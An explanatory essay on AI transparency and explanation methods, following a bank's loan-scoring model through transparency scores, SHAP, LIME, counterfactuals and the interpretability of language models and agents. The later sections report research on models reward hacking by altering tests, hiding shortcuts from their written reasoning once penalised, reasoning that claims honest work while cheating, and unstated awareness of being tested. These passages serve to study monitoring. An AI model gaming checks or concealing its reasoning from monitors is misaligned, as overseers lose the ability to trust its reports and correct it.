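IBM's score of 95 includes points for explaining that it had nothing to report or could not disclose something. It earned three points by stating that it had acquired no new data from human workers, since that answered the questions about where such data came from, what instructions the workers had and how they were paid. It earned another by explaining that a contract forbade it to disclose what it paid one data supplier. These answers are honest and save the reader from guessing, but the points reward candour more than the information supplied. Stanford HAI also credits IBM with giving enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data, but the scoring notes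 require no information about datasets that a company developed internally, and some of IBM's are not public.

Earning a point doesn't show that a figure is right. IBM reports that it trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. But 768 chips running continuously for 120 days would use about 2.2 million chip-hours. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as long pauses or chips that IBM used for other work. IBM still earned a point for each disclosure, because the indicators require only that a company disclose the figures, not that they be consistent.

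An outside auditor can check more than someone reading a developer's disclosures can. Schellman, an audit firm, saw IBM's training data for a certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Such a certificate is evidence about the company's procedures, but a bank's validator would still need to test the model on the bank's own cases.

### Which indicators would help an overseer

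Many of the 100 indicators serve other readers, such as environmental researchers or authors who want to know whether a company used their books. The table lists some indicators that would help the validator and the number of companies that earned the point for each.

| What the company discloses | What the validator could do with it | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | Know when to test again | 13 |
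| Tests of capabilities | Compare products before buying | 12 |
| Outside parties hired to assess risks | Ask them what they examined | 5 |
| Tests of risks, published at release | Look for known dangers | 4 |
| Tests of whether safeguards work | Decide what the bank must add | 3 |
| Subject matter of the training data | Spot gaps, such as few self-employed borrowers | 2 at most |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | Check the developer's results | 2 |
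| Overlap between training data and test data | Judge whether the test results are inflated | 0 |

Companies were also asked whether they document responsible use for businesses that build on their models, whether they report incidents of misuse, and whether users can see the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

None of the 100 definitions covers whether readers understood what a company disclosed. The 2023 and 2024 editions came a little closer by covering whether a company described risks in a way legible to laypersons, but the scorers judged the text without asking any laypersons to read it. *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, summarises a related proposal for regular transparency reports, in which developers would add narrative to help non-experts interpret the data. The narrative would probably help, but nobody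 would test whether it did.

### How disclosure fails

Public information can still be hard to find. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues searched public documents and also had an AI agent search them. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators. The researchers were specialists with a list of exactly what to look for, so a validator with a week to review a product would probably miss more.

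Smith and Luka report on a 2026 survey of 400 end users, developers and policymakers, in which only 32% of the end users had ever opened a model card. When asked what they most needed from transparency, 73% of all respondents chose being able to trust that outputs are accurate. A loan officer can learn a model's average error rate from a model card, but not whether a particular applicant's score is wrong. Length is another obstacle. Model cards began as short documents, but Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 ran to more than 100 pages.

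A developer can also publish a result that nobody else can check. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests. Suppose the loan-scoring company reports an error rate of 8% and the validator finds 12% on her own bank's files. Her customers may differ from those in the developer's test, the developer may have counted errors differently, or it may have tested the model on loans from its training data, which the model had partly memorised. Without the developer's data and method, she can't tell which explanation is right.

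Even good documentation goes out of date when the model changes. Amazon stated in 2024 that it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it disclosed no such protocol for its newer Nova models. A loan officer who has learned from experience when to overrule a model's score depends on this kind of notice.

Disclosure can also shift responsibility from the developer to the reader. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that transparency often leaves individuals to find information, interpret it and work out why it matters, and that it achieves little if they have no power to act on what they find. Suppose the developer mentions on page 40 of its documentation that it tested the model on very few self-employed borrowers. If the bank then wrongly refuses the courier, the developer can say that it warned the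 bank, even though the officer never saw the warning and the courier had no way to see it.

The 13 companies made much the same choices about what to disclose as a company would if it considered only its legal position. All 13 published their terms of use, which Wan and colleagues note can help a developer defend itself in court. Only four published tests of their models' risks at release, and Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose companies to lawsuits.

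The usual reply is that not everyone has to read the documents, as long as someone competent does. Few people read company accounts, but auditors and analysts do, and the public benefits. The bank's validator could play that role by turning the warning on page 40 into a rule that officers must review every self-employed applicant by hand. That answers part of Ananny and Crawford's objection, since she has the skill to interpret the warning and the authority to act on it. But the developer's documents describe the model only in general, so she can't learn from them why it gave the courier 31%.

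## How explanations of a model's prediction are produced

To learn why the model gave the courier 31%, someone has to run an explanation method on her application. Three common methods work on a finished model without anyone reading its parameters. Shapley values divide the score among the facts in the application, a local surrogate imitates the model for applicants similar to her, and a counterfactual finds a change that would reverse the decision. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, cites a British survey in which financial firms most often used Shapley values and other measures of feature importance. This all applies to models that score or classify, since explaining what a language model writes takes other techniques.

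### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. In a loan model, the facts in the application are the players, and the Shapley value divides among them the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score, such as the average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several existing explanation methods together on this basis and named the result SHAP.

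The calculation starts from the reference applicant and switches the facts to the real applicant's values one at a time, recording how far each switch moves the score. If the facts interact, the size of each movement depends on the order of the switches, so the method averages over every possible order. The share of fact *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

*F* is the set of all facts, and the sum runs over every group *S* that excludes fact *i*. *v(S)* is the model's score when the facts in *S* have the applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the facts in which exactly those in *S* come before fact *i*.

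Take a model with only two facts, in which a higher score is better and approval needs 40.

| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 60 (reference) | approve |
| low | normal | 50 | approve |
| normal | high | 45 | approve |
| low | high | 20 | refuse |

An applicant with low income and high debt scores 20, 40 points below the reference. Switching income first lowers the score by 10 points (60 to 50), and switching it after debt lowers it by 25 (45 to 20), so income's share is the average, −17.5. Switching debt lowers the score by 15 points if it is switched first and by 30 if it is switched after income, so its share is −22.5. The two shares add up to the full difference of −40, as they should.

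If the applicant's income were normal and her debt stayed high, the model would give her a score of 45 and approve the loan. But if the loan officer reads the explanation as "a normal income would restore 17.5 points", she will expect a score of 37.5 and tell the applicant that the bank would still refuse her. The explanation correctly divides the whole gap of 40 points, but the officer wanted to know the effect of changing income alone. The courier's officer made the same mistake, with the opposite result, when she advised clearing the card.

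The officer's reading would be right for some models. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent facts, each share is the fact's weight times the applicant's distance from the average, so returning the fact to its average restores the points. But the officer can't tell from the shares which kind of model produced them. If low income alone gave 42.5 and high debt alone gave 37.5, the shares would again be −17.5 and −22.5, but a normal income would leave the applicant at 37.5. Two banks could send two applicants identical explanations even though the same pay rise would get a loan from only one of the banks.

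Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one way of dividing a score meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, a missing fact must get a share of 0, and a fact's share must not shrink when a change to the model makes that fact matter more. The division is unique only after someone has decided what "missing" means. Most models can't run with an empty field, so the software fills it with values from other applicants, known as the background. If the bank compares the two-fact applicant with someone who also has a low income and scores 50, income gets a share of 0 and debt gets all 30 points.

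With twenty facts, the formula needs 524,288 groups for each fact. Software therefore usually estimates the shares from a sample, so the results vary.

### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a single case. For the courier it would work like this:

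1. The software makes several thousand altered copies of her application.
2. It runs the bank's model on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight of *exp(−D²/σ²)*, where *D* is the copy's distance from her real application and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few facts to the results, so that close copies count most.
5. It reports the weights of the linear model as the reasons for her score.

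LIME has helped engineers find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the program had learned a quirk of the dataset that would be useless on other data.

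The choice of *σ* can change the explanation. Suppose each altered copy of the two-fact applicant has one or both facts switched to normal. If *σ* is so small that only the copies with one switched fact count, LIME assigns −25 to income and −30 to debt. The officer would then correctly predict 45 if only income were normal. But she would expect 75 if both facts were normal, because the weights add up to −55, while the model gives 60. If *σ* is so large that all four cases count equally, LIME assigns −17.5 and −22.5, the same as the Shapley values.

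Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no linear model that is faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well the simple model matches the original on the altered copies of the case and showing the result to the user.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling a rejected loan applicant what would have got her the loan, which may matter more to her than how much each factor contributed to her score. In their example, the bank refused someone with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000.

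To find such a statement, the software searches for an altered application *x′* that minimises

*λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

The first part is small when the model's score *f(x′)* is close to the target *y′*, and the second part is small when *x′* is close to the real application *x*. The software raises *λ* until the score is near enough to the target.

The changes the software proposes depend on how it measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. With the simplest distance measure, the software proposed raising one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, which is impossible. They then divided each change by how much that fact typically varies between students, and used a measure that favours changing few facts. With this measure, the software left the grade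 average unchanged and proposed raising the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

For the two Black students in the examples, the counterfactual also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect on the prediction.

If a model refuses an applicant a loan because she has both a low income and high debt, the lender could truthfully tell her that a normal income would get her the loan, or that a normal level of debt would. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several such explanations, since the smallest change isn't always one the person can make.

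A counterfactual explanation describes an exact change that would alter a model's decision, but people's circumstances rarely change in exactly that way. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old who has to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, and assumes that saving even more can't hurt and that being 34 by then won't matter. With some models, both assumptions are wrong. The paper gives an example with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, where working more hours than the counterfactual specified turns an approval back into a refusal.

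The proposed remedy is to add a card that states when the advice holds. For a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice is to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. The card adds that this works as long as the applicant keeps more than 100 marks there and doesn't open a checking account, and that a new job may change the result. The provider has to work out these conditions so the applicant doesn't have to guess them. Working them out is fairly easy for a small decision tree. For a complicated model, the advice might hold only within a very narrow range, and the applicant would want to know that too before she starts saving.

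### Models that people can read

The two-fact model doesn't require an explanation method, because an officer with the table of four scores can see what any change would do. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models for important decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. Rudin points out that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. This argument works well against surrogates such as LIME but is weaker against counterfactuals, which don't imitate the model.

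Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 facts about a defendant. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar error rates. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimizes the error rate plus a penalty *λ* for each rule. With *λ* = 0.01, a rule stays only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

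Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error. (For 130 entries, the exact figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.)

The main objection to readable models is that they predict less well. Rudin calls this a myth for data that consists of meaningful facts, such as loan applications. In a project on New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the results to find and correct problems in the data.

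This evidence is limited, partly because much of it comes from Rudin's own projects. Rudin also notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, so beating it doesn't show that three rules can match the best neural network. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that advanced models can predict better but are often harder to explain. But they also cite a 2025 proposal by Alonso-Robisco and colleagues to constrain a credit model's logic during training, which is meant to improve both its predictions and its interpretability.

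A bank can compare the accuracy of a neural network and a readable regression for its own customers by training both on its past loans. If the network gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong and the regression gets 105 wrong, the bank can decide whether avoiding five errors justifies using a model that nobody can read. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The more certain drawback of readable models is the work of building them. Rudin concedes that good ones take hard computation and knowledge of the field, and that many organisations have no analysts who can build them.

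### Methods that disagree

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation methods. Explanations may not match what the model did, may change drastically after a small change in the data, and may not hold for other people. There is no accepted way to check whether they are correct, and misleading ones can look plausible. The paper collects other researchers' findings for supervisors, and the experiments behind such warnings vary considerably in strength.

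*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had seen two explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another treated it as a reason to approve.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in ways that tended to run in opposite directions for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, which had twenty facts per applicant. When the team showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations,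 in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

Two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction even when both calculations are correct. For the two-fact applicant, LIME can return −25 and −30 where the Shapley values are −17.5 and −22.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many reported disagreements are of this kind, since the methods compute different quantities. It recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, and then whether they treat missing facts the same way. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of intuitive properties, one of which is a form of faithfulness. If so, the bank will still have to choose what it wants to know, even with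 better software.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This could help if the training also makes the model simpler. But two methods can agree and both mislead the officer, as LIME with a large *σ* and Shapley values would in the two-fact case.

### Reasons that change from run to run

A bank that settles on one method may still get different explanations from it. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) observed that SHAP was widely used in credit risk models but that few people had studied whether its results stay the same from one model run to the next.

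Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested this on four datasets, two of them about credit, with models ranging from decision trees to neural networks. To see how much the explanations varied when the trained model and the applicant stayed the same, they drew five different backgrounds of 100 people, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. For one refusal in the German credit data, the top three reasons in the first run were the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. The model was confident about this refusal, and across the study high confidence did not guarantee stable reasons.

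A common measure of instability, the overall distance between two sets of shares, can be small even when the top reasons change. This matters when a bank's refusal letters list only the main reasons, because an applicant might ask for a smaller loan after reading one list but start saving after reading another.

Hwang and colleagues cite a study in which explanations became more stable as the background sample grew from 100 to 1,000 people, but required more computation. One of their own runs took about 24 hours for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds each. At that speed, a bank could explain a single refusal ten times in a couple of minutes and report only the reasons that recur.

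The type of model may also affect how consistent explanations are across samples. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) ranked the most important features for fraud detection in 30 samples of 200 cases. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, a model built from decision trees scored 0.99, while two neural networks scored about 0.50. Each model had its own version of SHAP, so the difference could come from the explanation software as well as the model.

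The way a fact is recorded can also affect the explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel then grouped ages into three, five or ten bands and explained the predictions for the same 120 people again. For between 45% and 94% of them, depending on the grouping, the predicted class stayed the same but the SHAP share for age changed more than it normally would from reruns alone.

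These results are less alarming than they sound, because the ranking of the features hardly changed. The grouping also altered the model's input, so a changed share may reflect a real change in how the model arrived at its prediction, as Patel acknowledges. When Patel reran LIME, it was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. LIME's measure of fit stayed almost constant while its weights changed, so the check that Ribeiro and colleagues suggested would not have detected the inconsistency.

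### Explanations that suit the bank

An engineer looking for a fault wants the most accurate explanation available, but a bank facing a discrimination complaint may prefer one that is hard to contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanation methods are useful in the first situation but unsuitable in the second. Without lying, the bank can choose the method, background and settings that give the result it likes best. For example, it could drop income from the two-fact applicant's reasons by comparing her only with other people on low incomes, and outsiders would have trouble showing that this was wrong.

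A dishonest developer can design a model to deceive the explanation method. LIME and SHAP both query the model with artificial combinations of facts, some of which no real applicant would have. Slack and colleagues, whose work Patel summarises, used this to make the explanations of a biased model look harmless. Patel also cites a warning that ordinary choices in preparing the data could make a discriminatory model look neutral under SHAP.

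Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would do better to test the decisions directly. This is persuasive for discrimination, because refusal rates by group are harder to misrepresent than a list of reasons. It is less persuasive for an applicant who wants to know what to change. She can check a counterfactual by making the change it describes and applying again, although she may have to save for two years first.

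### Whether an explanation depends on the model

Some methods have failed an even more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied maps that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained parameters with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroyed what the classifier had learned, so an explanation of it should have changed completely. The maps from Gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same.

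The maps that failed looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using the classifier. In a second test, they trained models on shuffled labels, so the models could only memorise the answers. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Later results were more mixed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that explanations do change when the network's parameters are randomised if the method leaves the network's gradients unmodified, as one version of SHAP does. (Gradients measure how the output reacts to small changes in the input.) *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results also depend on the images. On pictures with more than one object, only one of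 which determined the right label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the randomisation test. The test is still used, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model.

The pictures with several objects are useful because the researchers knew what a correct explanation would highlight. Nobody knows this for a real loan model, which is why Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the lack of a ground truth among the limitations. The bank's validator could create a ground truth by inventing applicants whose repayment depends only on their card balance, training a model on them, and checking that the explanations name the card balance. She could also scramble the parameters of a copy of the bank's model and see whether the explanations change. A method that fails either check is probably not worth using. Even if Shapley values passed both checks,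 the officer with the two-fact model would still predict 37.5.

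## How language models and AI agents can be explained

Suppose the supplier turns the language model in its lending product into an agent, a program in which the model carries out many steps by itself and uses tools such as search and email. When the courier applies again, the agent reads 60 pages of her bank statements, looks up her business in a public register, emails her about a missing invoice, runs the scoring model and writes a two-page recommendation to refuse her. The loan officer could look for the reasons in the text the language model wrote as it worked, or ask it to explain afterwards. Researchers could also try to interpret the numbers inside the model.

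### Why the methods for scoring models carry over badly

The exact formula for Shapley values is already slow with the twenty facts of a scoring model. The 60 pages of statements might contain 30,000 tokens, and for each token the formula would have to consider so many groups of other tokens that their number is about 9,000 digits long. Software can treat each page as a single fact instead, but then the officer learns only that page 14 mattered.

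Leaving out part of a text also has no clear meaning. Software can replace the courier's income with another applicant's, but there is no average sentence to put in place of "the bank did not return this payment". Deleting the word "not" would make the sentence false instead of removing the information it contains.

The output causes more trouble. A language model estimates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

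*P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)*

Here *x* is the model's entire input, and *y₁* to *yₙ* are the tokens it generates. Each factor is a separate prediction that depends on the text so far. Suppose the model generates "her income is too irregular" and, a few lines later, "refuse". A feature attribution for "refuse" may attribute it mostly to the model's own earlier sentence. That correctly explains one prediction, but the officer wanted to know what in the statements made the income look irregular.

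With an agent, the decisive step may come long before the final recommendation. For example, the register may list two firms with nearly the same name, and at step 3 the agent may have picked the wrong one, which went bankrupt in 2023. Every later step makes sense given that mistake. An attribution for the final recommendation would correctly point to the bankruptcy, but that wouldn't help the officer find the error.

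Counterfactuals transfer better to agents. The validator can change one fact and run the whole agent again, in a copy of the system that can't send real emails. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so she has to run each version many times. If the agent recommends refusal in 14 of 20 runs with the register entry and in 5 of 20 without it, the entry very probably affects its recommendation, though she still doesn't know how the agent used it.

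### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is in plain language and follows the order of the work, but its value to the officer depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output.

A model's written reasoning should be somewhat faithful to its actual calculation, because each token it writes becomes input for the next. The text is therefore part of the calculation it describes, and a long problem may be too hard to solve without written intermediate results. But the network also calculates a great deal between one token and the next, and none of that appears in the text.

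Researchers often measure faithfulness by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that a professor favours B.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

A few switches would happen anyway, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. Suppose each question has *k* options. The model switches to the hinted option *s* times and to some other option *r* times, and its reasoning mentions the hint in *m* of the *s* cases. Chance alone would send about *r / (k − 2)* switches to the hinted option, so a corrected score is

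*m / (s − r / (k − 2))*

Suppose a model answering four-option questions switches to the hinted answer 30 times and to one of the other two answers 6 times. Chance accounts for about 3 of the 30 switches to the hint, which leaves 27. If the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 9 of the 30 cases, the score is 9/27, or one third.

Researchers at Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the questions were a hard case for written reasoning, because a model can follow a hint without needing to write out any steps. The tests also cover only the influences that researchers thought to plant, so a model could mention every planted hint and still leave out the effect of an applicant's postcode on its decision.

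Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that a model in training often wrote out coherent plans to get around its task, and that another language model, GPT-4o, was very effective at detecting these plans by reading the text. So the officer can learn more from what the reasoning contains than from what it lacks. If the text gives the courier's surname as a reason for doubt, the bank has found a serious problem, but the surname may have had an effect even if the text doesn't give it as a reason.

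Training can make written reasoning less faithful. A model rewarded for good results sometimes learns shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task (known as reward hacking), such as altering a test instead of fixing the program. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

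If the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have reported a great improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

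A training penalty can make a model's stated reasoning misleading even when the penalty has a different purpose. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models with a common penalty that keeps a model's output close to that of an earlier version. With this penalty, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described actually solving the problem.

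Newer models may also need written reasoning less. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey adds that, according to OpenAI, the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models also differ in how much they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores above all current models on a benchmark of this ability. Some developers have pledged to keep reasoning readable, but a bank can't assume that a result for one version holds for the next.

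The validator can run a hint test of her own. She takes 200 old applications and adds a note to each saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. Then she checks how often the recommendation changes and how often the reasoning mentions the note. This tests the system the bank uses on the kind of files the bank handles. If the developer shows customers only a summary of the raw reasoning, her result will apply to the summary, which is what the officers read anyway.

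### Accounts given afterwards

The officer can also ask the agent why it recommended refusal, and it will answer in as much detail as she likes. But in a new session, it has only the application, the records of its earlier work and the recommendation, so it writes an explanation that fits them, as an outsider with the same papers could.

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from what it actually did, even in simple arithmetic. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model had learned from human text how people explain addition, and had separately learned a way of adding.

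The validator could give the same papers to a different model and ask it to explain the recommendation, to test whether the agent's explanation draws on information that only the agent has about its decision. If the second model gives the same reasons, the agent's explanation may still be right, but it isn't evidence that the agent has such information.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) borrows a distinction from political science between accounts that resemble a company's books, which follow set standards of accuracy, and accounts that are stories excusing or justifying what someone did. An agent's log of searches and emails is closer to the books, while its answer to the officer is closer to a story. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part in the whole process of giving an account, by supplying information, answering questions about it and accepting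 a judgement that may lead to a change. They note that an agent expecting such questions may have to decide in advance what information to keep.

That could have helped the courier. If the agent had recorded at step 3 that it matched her firm by name alone, it could have reported this when the officer asked. Without that record, it can only guess why it picked the wrong firm.

An agent's explanation may justify a decision even if nobody can trust it as a record of how the agent reached that decision. If the agent says that the courier missed three payments in March and cites the page, the officer can check the page to learn whether there is a good ground for refusal, which she needs to know for the courier's letter. The validator wants to know whether the agent refuses people for bad reasons, and would learn very little about that from the same check.

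### What researchers can read inside a model

As a language model processes a token, it keeps a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds to the numbers in this list, and the model uses their final values to predict the next token. Much of what the layers add comes from neurons. Each neuron calculates one number, called its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the residual stream.

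The simplest way to look inside is to stop halfway. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains a method called the logit lens, which takes the list *hₗ* after layer *l* and puts it straight through the last step of the model:

*LogitLens(hₗ) = W · norm(hₗ)*

The function *norm* rescales the list, and *W* turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the one the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. For the question "What is the number of legs on the animal that spins webs?", a researcher would look for "spider" in the middle layers, before "eight" appears at the end. Anthropic has since developed a related tool, the J-lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that the intermediate steps of a problem should appear in the residual stream, because everything that passes from one layer to the next goes through it.

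Researchers have had more trouble interpreting single neurons, since the same neuron often responds to unrelated texts. Many therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the neurons' activity as a larger number of features that are easier to interpret. But they then study an approximation of the model, which was also Rudin's objection to methods like LIME.

Several groups returned to neurons in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used this to trace what caused an output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about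 a password-cracking tool and one about a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

In research on how language models recall facts, researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. People can therefore interpret how a model represents a fact even when it is spread across the network.

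The interpretability company Goodfire makes the boldest claims. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds, including what counts as one job.

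The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea more strictly. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and another model used only that description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because a wrong description would lead to wrong predictions. However, the comparison passages were random. It is easier to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one than from a passage about Utah, so the descriptions may be less exact than the 95% figure suggests.

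Even if every neuron had a short, true description, there would be too many descriptions to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token for their predictions to stay almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one description a second, a person would need more than three days without stopping to read those for a single token. Methods for tracing causes try to find the neurons that matter to one particular question, which may be far fewer.

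Another approach translates a model's numerical activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes a set of activations in writing, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

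Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions pointed to cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its text, including its written reasoning. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could help rebuild the numbers and still include a false statement, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

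### What researchers can use and what a bank could use

All of these tools need access to a model's internal numbers. Normally only the developer's own staff have that access for Claude or Gemini, but anyone with the skill and the computers can try the tools on a model with published weights. The public website Neuronpedia hosts tools and data from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, data on 8.6 million neurons in nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Even if each explanation covered a different neuron, most of the neurons would have none.

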